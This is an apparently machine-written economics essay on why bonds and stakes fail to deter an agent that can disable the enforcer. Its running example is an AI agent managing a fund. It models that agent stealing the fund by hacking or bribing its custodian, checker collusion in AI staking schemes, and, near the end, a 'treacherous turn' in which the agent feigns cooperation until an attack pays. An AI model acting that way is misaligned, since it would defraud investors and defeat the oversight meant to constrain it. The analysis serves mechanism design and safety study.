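# When defection disables the enforcer: the limits of bonds and forfeiture

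## Why does a bond stop deterring when defection can disable the enforcer?

A bond is something of value that one party hands over or locks up and will lose if it breaks an agreement. Tenants leave deposits with landlords, builders lodge money that the client may keep if the work stops halfway, and courts release defendants who put up bail. Blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers maintain without a central operator, also use bonds. The participants who check transactions lock up tokens, and the ledger's software confiscates tokens from those who provably break its rules, a penalty known as slashing. Economists and programmers also call a bond collateral or a stake. Forfeiture means taking or destroying the bond, and it punishes defection, which means breaking the agreement for one's own gain.

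A bond deters only if an enforcer can take it after a defection. The enforcer is the person or mechanism that decides the bond is forfeit and carries out that decision. In everyday cases, the person who posted the bond can't disable the enforcer. A builder who walks off a site, for example, can't disable the court that will award his deposit to the client. But some agents can defect in a way that also disables the enforcer, and for them the usual calculations of how large a bond should be are wrong, sometimes by a factor of a hundred.

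In the example used throughout, an AI agent (a software system that carries out long tasks on its own) manages a $100 million fund for a group of investors. It can place trades and move money without asking anyone. Before it starts, it posts a bond with a custodian, a firm that holds assets on behalf of others. The custodian returns the bond at the end of the contract if the agent has kept to its mandate, but pays it to the investors if the agent steals. The arithmetic is the same whether or not the agent legally owns the bond, as long as the prospect of losing it affects what the agent does.

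### The ordinary rule

Suppose first that the agent can divert a modest sum, G, into its own account. The investors are certain to notice, but the custodian collects the bond, B, only with probability c, because paperwork may go astray or a judge may freeze the transfer. The continuation value, V, is what the agent expects to gain from further cooperation, apart from getting its bond back. For a fund manager, V is mostly future fees.

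If the agent cooperates, it ends up with B + V. If it defects, it has G, it loses the future fees, and it keeps the bond in those cases where collection fails, which makes G + (1 − c)B. Cooperation is at least as good when

cB + V ≥ G.

Suppose the agent can steal $5 million and its future fees are worth $2 million. A custodian that always collects needs a bond of $3 million. One that collects half the time needs $6 million, and one that collects a tenth of the time needs $30 million. A larger penalty makes up for an unreliable enforcer, much as a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine deters roughly as well as a certain fine of $100. As long as c, the probability of collection, stays above zero, some bond is large enough to deter theft.

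Continuation value, the future income a participant would lose if caught cheating, can substitute for a bond. *AME* (2026), a scheme for dividing revenue among the contributors to generative AI systems, has a minimum stake that falls as this income rises. If the income is large enough, participants have no reason to cheat even with a very small stake.

However, the things that raise V tend to raise G as well. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models AI agents that sell services and build up a reputation, and in the model a better reputation brings in more business. More business gives an agent more future income to protect, but it also means the agent handles more of other people's money at any moment, so it can steal more. A fund manager with ten good years behind it has a lot to lose, but by then its clients have probably trusted it with a larger fund.

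### Four ways collection can fail

In the ordinary rule, a single number, c, covers every reason the custodian might end up without the bond, even though these reasons differ and need different remedies.

The relationship may end before anyone discovers the defection. Suppose the agent's contract ends in December, the custodian returns the bond in January, and the investors find out in February what the agent did in November. The custodian has nothing left to take, and the agent had no future fees to lose either. Holding the bond for longer after the contract ends would help, although a known final round also affects behavior in earlier rounds.

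A defector may disappear before it can be punished. Legal scholars call such a party a "disappearing defendant". Earlier writers used the term as a synonym for a "judgment-proof" injurer, but Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, reserve the latter for someone whom a court can find but who cannot pay. Software can disappear easily. The agent that Gatta and colleagues describe can cheat, drop the identity it traded under and return to the market under a new one, possibly at low cost. A deposit with a custodian works well against this problem because the custodian already holds the money and doesn't need to find the agent. But an agent that disappears still escapes penalties beyond the deposit, such as a lawsuit and much of the damage to its reputation.

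The bond may have lost its value. If the agent posted shares in the company that built it, news of the theft could make those shares almost worthless within the hour, and the custodian would then have little to seize. Partial penalties can also shrink a bond. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) studies firms that run a language model for paying customers and post a stake meant to deter the firms from substituting a cheaper model. Each detected substitution costs the firm a fraction of its remaining stake, so the firm has less to lose after every penalty, while the saving from cheating on each query stays the same.

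Finally, the defector may have disabled the enforcer. The agent might break into the custodian's systems, corrupt the official who signs the forfeiture order, or become so powerful that nobody dares to sign it. Nobody can then take the bond, even if it is large, has kept its value and is still where the agent left it. A defection that has this result when it succeeds is a disabling defection. Longer holding periods and safer assets do nothing against it.

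Nuclear strategists faced the same problem in the 1950s. Wohlstetter (1958) wrote in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that to deter an attack means "being able to strike back in spite of it," so the deterrent value of a penalty depends on how much of it would be left after the attack. He was arguing against the view that a few hydrogen bombs would deter any aggressor. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that aggression would still be folly even if the Russians had ten thousand missiles with warheads and the Americans had ten bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter objected that Rovere had assumed the bombs could be delivered. The attacker would strike the bombers first, and Wohlstetter put the chance of one surviving at around one in a million, even if they were dispersed in heavily protected shelters.

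### The bond that a disabling defection requires

Now suppose the agent plans one operation that moves the whole $100 million fund out and also cripples the custodian's ability to seize the bond. The prize, W, is what a successful disabling defection is worth to the defector, and the success chance, s, is the probability that the defection disables the enforcer.

If the operation works, the agent has the prize and recovers its bond, W + B. If the operation fails, the investors get their money back, the custodian takes the bond and nobody hires the agent again, so it ends with nothing. On average, then, the attack yields s(W + B), against B + V for cooperation. The agent cooperates if

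B + V ≥ s(W + B).

Collecting the terms in B on the left gives (1 − s)B ≥ sW − V, and dividing by 1 − s gives the bond that deterrence requires:

B ≥ (sW − V)/(1 − s).

For a prize of $100 million the formula produces these figures.

| Success chance s | Bond needed if V = 0 | Bond needed if V = $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $11 million | none |
| 0.2 | $25 million | none |
| 0.5 | $100 million | $60 million |
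| 0.9 | $900 million | $700 million |
| 0.99 | $9.9 billion | $7.9 billion |
| 1 | no bond is enough | no bond is enough |

If the attack has an even chance of succeeding, the bond has to equal the prize. At a 90% chance it has to be nine times the prize, and at 99%, ninety-nine times. That last increase comes almost entirely from the lower chance of losing the bond. Between s = 0.9 and s = 0.99, that chance drops from one in ten to one in a hundred, so each dollar of bond adds a tenth as much to the expected penalty, while the average gain from attacking rises only from $90 million to $99 million. If the agent lost the bond even after a successful attack, a bond of sW − V would be enough, and that never exceeds the prize.

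The formula is the ordinary rule with c set at 1 − s and G at sW. In the ordinary rule, a designer can treat the gain and the chance of collection as separate facts and raise the bond until it covers both. When defection can disable the enforcer, the same success wins the prize and saves the bond, so a more capable agent expects a larger gain and a smaller penalty. A custodian's past record is also a poor guide to s. The custodian may have collected from nine defaulters in ten, but those defaulters were mostly people who stopped paying, and few of them had attacked it.

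When s is close to 1, slightly underestimating it can make the bond much too small. A custodian that believes the agent has a 90 percent chance of success will ask for $900 million. If the true chance is 95 percent, the bond needed to be $1.9 billion.

In the right-hand column of the table, the agent has $20 million of future fees to protect and needs no bond until its chance of success passes one in five. Beyond that point, each dollar of continuation value replaces more than a dollar of bond, because a successful attacker gets its bond back but loses the fees. The $20 million in fees replaces $200 million of bond at s = 0.9 and $2 billion at s = 0.99. But if the agent could rob one set of investors and keep its other clients, it would also keep the fees after a successful attack, and a dollar of V would then deter no better than a dollar of B.

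The derivation assumes that a failed attack leaves the agent with none of the prize, which lowers the required bond. Cochinescu (2026), in *ECO/CPO-DAG*, a staking scheme for firms that report on goods in a supply chain, derives the required stake both with and without this assumption. Suppose a firm gains g by lying and is detected with probability p. If detection reverses the gain, the stake must exceed (1 − p)g/p. If the firm keeps the gain, because the counterfeit part is already installed or the payment has cleared, the stake must exceed g/p, which Cochinescu treats as the safer target for a designer. The first condition has the same form as the disabling formula without continuation value, with p replacing 1 − s. If the agent in the fund example likewise keeps the prize after a failed attack, the bond becomes (W − V)/(1 − s). With V at zero, that is $111 million at s = 0.1, $200 million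 at 0.5 and $1 billion at 0.9.

The algebra matches, but p and s measure different things. A designer can raise the chance of detection by adding observers, and Cochinescu calculates how fast it rises with their number. But once the agent can block the confiscation itself, adding observers doesn't help, because the agent wouldn't lose the bond even if all of them saw the theft.

### Certain success and limited wealth

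The formula would divide by zero at s = 1, so we return to the condition for cooperation, which becomes B + V ≥ W + B. The bond cancels, leaving V ≥ W. An agent that is sure to win gets its bond back whatever it does, so the size of the bond cannot affect its choice. It cooperates only if the continuation value of honest service is at least as large as the prize. In the example, the agent would need future fees worth at least $100 million. With fees of $20 million, it attacks regardless of the bond.

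In practice the agent runs out of money long before that. Nobody can post more than they own or can borrow, and scholars of accident law have studied the consequences as the judgment-proof problem. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) observed that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because a court can take only $30,000. He also describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant whose failure could cause billions of dollars in damage. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and then spend too little on safety. In his model, where injurers must pay for any harm they cause, those with few enough assets take no care, and above that level care rises with wealth.

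In Shavell's model, the court always finds the injurer and can take everything the injurer owns, yet deterrence is still limited by the injurer's wealth. When defection can disable the enforcer, the enforcer may also fail to collect. Solving the deterrence condition for s, the agent's chance of success, shows that a bond B deters the agent only if s is no higher than (B + V)/(B + W). An agent with $10 million in total wealth and no future fees cannot be deterred once its chance of success against the custodian exceeds 9 percent. With $50 million, the limit is one in three, and adding future fees of $20 million raises it to about 47 percent. A contract cannot raise these limits by naming a bigger penalty, because the agent does not have the money to pay it.

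One response is to require agents to have a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such requirements can improve decisions about risky activities but may also exclude people with few assets who ought to take part. A minimum high enough to deter a capable attacker would leave very few candidates, for example if managing a $100 million fund required $900 million in assets.

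Another response is to let someone richer post the bond, perhaps the company that built the agent. Shavell's analysis of liability insurance suggests that clients will take care if insurers can observe how careful they are and charge careless ones more, but will have weaker reasons to be careful than they had without insurance if insurers can't observe this. A sponsor with $900 million at risk would likewise have a strong reason to watch the agent closely. But the agent itself loses nothing when the custodian takes the sponsor's money, unless the sponsor can pass the loss on to it, which again requires an enforcer.

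Posting a bond also ties up money, which is costly even for an agent that behaves. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, a design for an economy of AI agents with different owners, estimate that locking up $376,259 for one day costs only about $52, at a yield of 5 percent a year. At the same yield, a $900 million bond for the fund manager would cost $45 million a year, nearly half of the fund it protects, and the $9.9 billion bond would cost $495 million a year, almost five times the fund. The custodian could reduce the cost by investing the money for the agent, but safe investments earn little, and risky ones bring back the problem of a bond that loses its value.

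### What staking formulas for AI agents take for granted

AI agents now trade, buy computing power and hire one another, and several recent designs would have them post stakes against misconduct. The formulas differ in detail, but in all of them the penalty follows once the system detects a defection.

Shang and colleagues describe the basic test as "used, often implicitly" across services that run language models under stake. It predicts that a provider will be honest if the chance of an audit, times the fraction of the stake that a detected cheat loses, times the stake, is at least as large as the saving from cheating. They criticize the test for overlooking repeated cheating. Each penalty shrinks the stake, so three existing designs that pass the test for a single decision still let a persistent cheat come out ahead, by between 1.5 and 8 percent of honest earnings. Their repair includes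 more frequent audits after suspicious results and a slower release of stakes. Their basic model, however, assumes an honest verifier and irreversible slashing. An added analysis covers collusion and mistaken audits, which are problems on the enforcer's side, but the test they set out to correct has no term for a provider that stops the slashing.

Gatta and colleagues treat the slashed stake as a certain loss and subtract it directly from what a cheating agent takes. *BE-CTDE* (2026) is a design for groups of learning agents in which software flags anomalous behavior and a flagged agent forfeits its stake. No step between the flag and the forfeiture can fail, so the agent's expected loss is the stake times the chance of a flag. The system shares part of the forfeited money among the unflagged agents and destroys the rest.

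Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, is more open about the gap. He proposes limiting how much money an AI agent may handle according to how well it does in adversarial tests, and suggests that agents could deposit computing time, which they would forfeit for breaking a contract. He leaves the enforcement mechanism to later work and states that the theorems hold under any mechanism that "faithfully implements" the limits. He also notes that a mechanism could fail to do this if agents with a vote on the safety thresholds band together and lower them. A defection that disables the enforcer also stops the mechanism from implementing the limits faithfully, so the theorems do not cover it.

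Ruan and Zhang give the fullest worked example. Their minimum stake is the expected profit from defection, divided by the product of the detection probability and the fraction of the stake slashed. They put the detection probability at about 0.805 and the fraction at 0.33, so the stake is roughly 3.76 times what the agent could steal. For a task that exposes $100,000, this gives the $376,259 mentioned above. The required stake falls as detection becomes more likely. Their formula assumes that an agent that is caught is always slashed.

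The missing term is the probability s that the agent can block the slashing. It reduces the expected penalty by a factor of 1 − s, so the stake must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − s) to compensate. At s = 0.01, the required stake rises only from $376,259 to about $380,000. It doubles at s = 0.5 and reaches $37.6 million at s = 0.99. Ruan and Zhang recommend tripling the minimum stake to allow for errors in the detection estimate. If that estimate was right, the tripled stake would still deter an agent with up to a two-thirds chance of blocking the penalty.

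Leaving the term out is reasonable for a small agent on a large public blockchain. An agent that earns a few dollars a task cannot rewrite the ledger, and Ruan and Zhang let only human overseers change the core contracts. The assumption looks weaker for the parts of the system that decide whether the agent has cheated, which are closer to the agent.

Ruan and Zhang's detection probability of 0.805 is an average over groups of checkers with different numbers of colluders. Three agents perform the same task, and the system accepts what the majority reports. If all three are honest, they catch a cheat with probability 0.875. If one colludes, the probability is 0.75. If two collude, they outvote the honest one, and detection falls to zero. Ruan and Zhang assume that each agent is willing to collude with probability 0.12, independently of the others, so a captured majority has a weight of only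 about 4 percent in the average. Averaging is reasonable when colluders end up in the majority by chance, but an agent that has arranged the majority for itself faces a detection probability of zero. Ruan and Zhang state elsewhere in their analysis that no finite stake deters an attack that the system cannot detect, and a captured majority makes such an attack possible.

An attacker could also bribe the human adjudicators. Seven of them oversee a task, each with a stake of $14,286 when the task exposes $100,000, and Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing the necessary five would cost at least 71 percent of the task's value. They conclude that bribery is unprofitable for an attacker who would gain less than that. But the $376,259 stake is meant for their highest risk class, in which they assume that one agent can take the task's full value. Such an agent could spend about $71,000 on bribes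 and, if they saved its stake, still gain roughly $29,000.

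## Does cooperation collapse when everyone knows the last round?

When both sides know when their relationship will end, each can cheat in the last round without losing later business. Economists call this the last-period problem, and their simplest model predicts that it spreads backward until nobody cooperates at any stage. The model uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

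Suppose two fund managers agree to swap research once a month. A manager cooperates by sending honest work and defects by sending junk. If both cooperate, each makes $3,000 that month, and if both defect, each makes $1,000. If only one defects, the defector makes $5,000 and the other makes nothing. Defecting therefore pays $2,000 more if the other manager cooperates and $1,000 more if the other defects, so if they swap only once, both defect.

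### Solving the game from its last month

Now suppose the contract runs for exactly ten months and both managers know it. Backward induction means solving such a game from its last move back to its first. In month ten, neither manager can retaliate later, so they face the one-month game again and both cheat. Because both will cheat in month ten whatever happens in month nine, honesty in month nine can't earn honesty the next month. Only that month's income matters, and cheating brings in more, so both cheat in month nine too. The same reasoning applies to month eight, and so on back to month one. This backward spread of defection is called unraveling. Each manager makes $10,000 over the contract, when both could have made $30,000.

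Without a bond, the rule for cooperation is V ≥ G, where V is the continuation value and G is the gain from defecting, here $2,000 against an honest partner. V is zero in month ten because no months follow, and backward induction shows that it is also zero in every earlier month. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a study of language-model agents that can gossip about one another, proves the same result for a game in which one player gives up some of its own payoff to help another. When the number of rounds is fixed and known, refusing to help is the only rational choice in every round, however many there are.

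The further back the argument goes, the more the players must assume about each other. To cheat in month ten, a manager only needs to compare two sums of money. To cheat in month nine for the reason given, the manager must also expect the partner to cheat in month ten. In month eight, the manager must expect the partner to reason the same way about month nine, and by month one the argument depends on a chain of nine expectations.

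### An end that nobody can date

Suppose instead that the contract has no end date. After each month it continues with probability δ and otherwise ends. Suppose also that both managers play a strategy called grim trigger, in which each stays honest until the other cheats and then always cheats.

Counting in thousands of dollars, a manager who stays honest expects 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A manager who cheats at once gets 5 this month and 1 in every later month, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good when

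3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least one half. In general, the threshold is the gain from cheating an honest partner (here 2) divided by the difference between the cheater's payoff that month and each side's payoff when both cheat (here 4).

At δ = 0.5 the contract lasts two months on average. In theory, then, managers can stay honest in a contract that will probably end within two months, but not in one they know will last exactly ten. Honesty is again possible when V ≥ G. Mutual honesty is worth $2,000 a month more than mutual cheating, and the managers expect δ/(1 − δ) further months, so V is $2,000 at δ = 0.5 and $8,000 at δ = 0.8. Even when V ≥ G, two managers who each expect the other to cheat will both cheat.

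Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, tested how well people follow this rule. Their subjects knew they were playing against a computer that used grim trigger, and the payoffs again put the threshold at one half. Among university students, cooperation in the first round rose from 10 percent when δ was 0.1 to 76 percent when it was 0.7. People evidently respond to the chance of future dealings, although no more than 3 percent of any group followed the theory perfectly.

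### Doubt about the other player

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that doubt about a player's options, motives or behavior can be enough to sustain cooperation for a while, even when everyone knows which round is the last.

A simplified calculation shows how little doubt it takes. Suppose a manager in the ten-month contract thinks that the partner either plays grim trigger, with probability p, or always cheats. If the manager also plays grim trigger, the ten months bring in $30,000 against the first kind of partner and $9,000 against the second. Cheating from the start brings in $14,000 and $10,000. Grim trigger is the better of these two plans when

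30p + 9(1 − p) ≥ 14p + 10(1 − p),

which holds when p is at least 1/17, or about 6 percent. In a four-month contract p would have to be 20 percent. A longer contract offers more months of mutual honesty to gain, while the most a manager can lose by trusting a cheat is still one bad month.

Kreps and colleagues' argument also holds when neither manager is the honest type. A selfish manager has reason to imitate an honest one until near the end, because the first act of cheating would reveal the selfishness and end the profitable months. Against a partner who is sure to stay honest until betrayed, the best plan is nine honest months and then one of cheating, which earns $32,000. Doubt about whether a manager is honest therefore postpones defection, but a selfish player still defects in the last round.

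Doubt about which round is last can also help. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible. Common knowledge means that both players know the number, both know that the other knows it, and so on without limit.

### A punishment for the last month

Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, found that cooperation can survive a known last round even when the players have no doubts about each other. The managers' contract fails under backward induction because month ten can end in only one way, whatever they did earlier. That argument doesn't hold if the one-month game has two equilibria, meaning two pairs of choices that neither player would want to abandon alone, and the players prefer one to the other.

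Suppose each manager can also sue. If both sue, each loses $2,000 in legal fees. If only one sues, that manager still loses $2,000, and the other, caught unprepared, loses $3,000. A manager does best to sue when expecting a lawsuit and to send junk when expecting junk, so both suing and both sending junk are equilibria. The managers can now agree to be honest for nine months, then in month ten to exchange junk if nobody has cheated and sue each other if somebody has. Cheating in month nine gains a manager $2,000 but costs $3,000 in month ten, when the cheater loses $2,000 instead of earning $1,000.

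The threat is weak because, after a betrayal in month nine, both managers would be $3,000 better off if they dropped the matter and exchanged junk as planned. A manager who expects this forgiveness has no reason not to betray the other. The plan also doesn't make the managers honest in month ten.

A bond can also prevent cheating in month ten. Suppose each manager leaves money with a custodian until after the contract ends. The custodian takes the bond of whoever cheats first, or both bonds if they cheat in the same month, and a betrayed manager may then retaliate without penalty. Cheating in month ten gains at most $2,000, so any bond above $2,000 makes honesty the better choice, whatever the partner does. Since both managers would then be honest in month ten, a manager who cheats in month nine loses both the bond and the benefit of an honest final month. The same reasoning applies to each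 earlier month, so both managers stay honest from month one.

Pensions and deferred pay work the same way when an employee can still lose them after the last day of work. Holding the managers' bonds in effect adds an eleventh month in which only the custodian acts, so it works only if the custodian is still there that month and able to collect.

### What people do

Backward induction predicts that people will not cooperate in any round. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) tested this with 212 students at New York University. Each student played 20 or 30 games, changing partners at random after every game. Games lasted either four or eight rounds, and the students knew the length in advance. In each round, both players got 51 points if both cooperated and 39 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 87 points and the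 other player got 5 in the harsh version, compared with 63 and 22 in the mild version.

The second column of the table shows the probability a player must assign to the partner playing grim trigger before cooperation beats constant defection. It uses the same calculation that gave 6 percent for the fund managers.

| Game | Confidence needed | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
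|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Harsh, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Mild, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Mild, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

Once the students had some experience, almost nobody cooperated in the last round, but first-round cooperation ranged from 20 to 88 percent and closely followed the confidence column. In the two middle rows, one game is twice as long as the other, so a player has to reason back through twice as many rounds. If people cooperate early only because they can't think that far ahead, the longer game should have produced more cooperation, but over the whole experiment the difference was not statistically significant. Longer games seem to encourage cooperation mainly by making it worth more.

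Defection did move to earlier rounds. In the mild eight-round game, the round in which cooperation most often broke down after a good start moved one round earlier for every ten games played. Players also increasingly cooperated until a chosen round or until betrayed, then defected for good. This pattern fitted 60 percent of play at the start and 85 percent by the end. Embrey and colleagues then fitted a learning model to each student and simulated 1,000 games. In three of the four versions, simulated cooperation soon fell below 10 percent. In the mild eight-round game it was still declining at the end, but so slowly that first-round cooperation could stay above 80 percent even after long experience.

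A single afternoon in a laboratory is too short to show where such a slow process ends. For *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) therefore brought the same people back on twenty consecutive weekdays. They recruited 113 participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, and 94 completed the study. Each day, participants played twenty ten-round games against randomly assigned, anonymous partners, up to 400 games in all. The payoffs were mild. Each player earned 5 points if both cooperated and 3 if both defected, and if only one defected, the defector earned 7 and the cooperator 1.

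For about a week, players first defected in earlier and earlier rounds, much as they had in the shorter experiments, but from around day seven the daily distribution of first defections no longer changed significantly. Mao and colleagues attribute this to 36 of the 94 players, who almost always cooperated for as long as their partner did, including in round ten. They kept doing so even though they earned less than the others on every day after the first. Most of the other 58 moved their first defection earlier, to somewhere between rounds seven and ten, and kept it there, because defecting even earlier would have meant losing profitable rounds with the cooperators.

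Kreps and colleagues' theory predicts roughly this if a large minority is the honest type. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller varied the players' beliefs directly. In one version, each player had an even chance of meeting a computer that copied its opponent's previous move. In another, the chance was one in a thousand. People cooperated more in the first. The reputation theory has also had failures. Embrey and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Cox, Jones, Pflum and Healy that showed the first mover how the second mover had behaved in earlier games. According to the theory, removing doubt about the second mover should have reduced cooperation, but cooperation increased.

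These results are limited evidence about large bonds because the stakes were small. Mao and colleagues paid players an average of $4.47 a session, or about 22 cents per ten-round game. A resilient cooperator therefore gave up a few cents at a time, which doesn't show that four in ten fund managers would turn down $100 million.

### What AI models do

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, compared games with a known and an unknown last round. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, pairing each model with every other and with a copy of itself. When the prompt specified at least ten rounds, all the models cooperated throughout. When it specified exactly ten, cooperation did not unravel from the last round backward in any of the models. Four still cooperated in every round, although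 defecting in the last would have earned them more and no partner could have punished it. GPT-5 defected in round ten of all its games but never earlier.

Their restraint may have depended on the wording of the prompt, which was deliberately neutral. It described the final reward as the points a model accumulated but didn't tell the model to pursue them. In a separate test with no stated last round, Pal and colleagues added one sentence telling the models to maximize their own points, and Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini then defected almost all the time. An AI agent that manages money will usually have a similar instruction.

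*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave all its models such an instruction. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning, in four games where individual gain conflicts with joint gain. When a game was played only once, which puts players in the same position as a known last round, the newer models defected nearly every time. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, often cooperated. The models achieved 7 percent of the possible joint gain with no arrangement to support cooperation, 59 percent when the game was repeated with a continuation probability of 0.8, and 70 percent when players could hand their decisions to a mediator.

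Contracts did best, at 80 percent. Of these arrangements, a contract is the closest to a bond, because the players agree in advance on payments that depend on what each of them does. The experiment's software made the payments automatically, and no model could stop them. *CoopEval* contains no game with a known last round, because the theory it tests requires players not to know which round is last.

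Hiding the last round can also mislead researchers. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that models cooperated at rates of 89 to 95 percent through the last round of a fifteen-round game. The prompts did not state the game's length. The paper's first version still treated this cooperation as a departure from backward induction, and a later version withdrew the comparison.

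*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the broadest test with an announced end, covering 25 models, among them Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In ten-round cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.6 started at close to 100 percent cooperation and was still at 57 percent in round ten. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 percent of the time through round nine and never in round ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro also never cooperated in the final round. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round.

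Affonso reads the Claude result as cooperation for its own sake, though he allows that the models may not apply backward induction. The decline to 57 percent may reflect retaliation rather than the known ending, because the frontier models played against programmed opponents, some of which always defect, and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after only 4.5 percent of its opponents' defections. Retaliation cannot explain why Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation dropped to zero in a single round. Each frontier model played each combination of game and opponent only once, so the exact percentages are rough. No published test with a known last round seems to cover newer models.

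Deadlines also changed one model's behavior in a richer setting. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. Nine were open-ended and twelve had a stated deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of its eight games with deadlines. Payne scored actions on a scale where 450 marks the first use of battlefield nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's median peak score was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one.

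In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for eighteen turns, and Gemini cited that record in predicting a conventional attack on the final turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which the simulation's random accidents turned into all-out war. GPT-5.2's only other all-out war also resulted from an accident. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time from that of the story. Still, a player that will lose for good at the deadline has little continuation value left to protect, so the theory would predict a sudden strike late in the game.

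### A last round that a player can choose

In the research-swapping contract and the laboratory games, players can prepare for the last round or try to guess it, but they cannot cause it. A contract sets the end date, an experimenter announces ten rounds, or a random draw stops the game. In Duffy and colleagues' experiment, the chance of another round stayed the same throughout a game, so a player with good reason to cooperate in round one had equally good reason later. Yet many players cooperated at first and then defected in a round they apparently expected to be the last, and they did so more as they gained experience.

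A defection that disables the enforcer lets a player make the current round the last one that matters, so the remedies for a fixed end lose much of their force. A high continuation probability deters defection only through punishment in later rounds, and a successful attacker escapes that punishment however long the relationship might have lasted. It therefore helps no more than a longer holding period does.

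The investors could try to end the relationship first, but this starts a new kind of unraveling. Take the agent with the $100 million fund again. A $50 million bond and $20 million of future fees deter it as long as its success chance, s, stays below about 47 percent. Suppose s is 10 percent in the first year and rises by five points a year, reaching 45 percent in year eight and 50 percent in year nine. The investors might plan to dismiss the agent at the end of year eight. But if the agent knows this, it will attack in year eight, because it has no future fees left to protect and the bond alone deters it only while s is below one-third. Dismissing it at the end of year seven or year six fails for the same reason, since s is already 40 percent in year seven and 35 percent in year six. The latest the investors can safely dismiss the agent is the end of year five, when s is 30 percent.

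The bond stops the unraveling there. Without one, any chance of success would make an attack worthwhile in the final year, and the investors could never announce a safe date for dismissal.

This assumes that the investors know s as well as the agent does. When the end is fixed, both sides know when it will come. When the agent chooses the end, it alone may know how close the end is, and it can gain by waiting. If the investors never plan to dismiss it, an attack first becomes worthwhile in year nine, when it yields $75 million on average against $70 million for continued honesty. But an attack in year ten would yield $82.5 million, and the agent would collect another year's fees in the meantime. The agent therefore has reason to keep cooperating after the bond has stopped deterring it. Writers on AI call the eventual switch from cooperation to attack the treacherous turn.

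## How do employers keep workers honest in their last year?

Most careers end on a date that both worker and employer can foresee, so employment is a common case of the last-period problem. Threatening to fire someone who is about to retire achieves little. Economists usually propose making sure the worker still has money to lose on the last day, but they disagree about who should put it up and why workers themselves so rarely do.

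### A bond that lasts until retirement

In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), Becker and Stigler considered police officers, inspectors and others who might take bribes instead of enforcing the law. In their scheme, recruits pay a bond when they join, receive interest on it every year, and get it back if they retire with a clean record.

Suppose a city hires a building inspector for $50,000 a year, which is what he could earn elsewhere. He could take $2,000 a year in bribes. Each year the city has a one-in-ten chance of catching him, and if it does, it fires him and keeps his bond. Call the yearly gain from bribery v (a different quantity from the continuation value V) and the chance of getting caught p. The inspector could earn the same salary elsewhere, so he has no continuation value to lose, and the ordinary rule for a bond becomes pB ≥ v, or

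B ≥ v/p.

The bond must be at least $20,000. At 5 percent interest, the city pays the inspector $1,000 a year, which compensates him for having his money tied up. Because the city pays the interest out each year, the amount at risk stays at $20,000. He faces the same choice in year thirty as in year one, so his incentive to stay honest doesn't unravel backward from the last year.

In *Corruption Lecture*, a set of slides for an MIT economics course, Olken assumes that a caught official also loses the bribe, which would lower the bond to $18,000.

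The probability p is the chance that the inspector loses his bond, which can be much lower than the chance that somebody checks his work. Olken raised the probability of a government audit from 4 percent to certainty in Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money, and the share of spending that went missing fell from about 28 percent to 19 percent. The auditors found something wrong in 90 percent of the villages, but mostly missing receipts and skipped procedures, which seldom prove theft. An employer who set p at 1 because audits were certain would ask for far too small a bond.

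### The threat of losing a good job

An employer can also deter cheating by paying more than the worker could earn elsewhere, so that a dismissed worker loses income. Economists call this extra pay an efficiency wage. In the best-known model, which Shapiro and Stiglitz published in 1984, employers all try to pay more than the others, and this pushes wages above the level at which everyone who wants a job can find one. The resulting unemployment increases the loss from dismissal.

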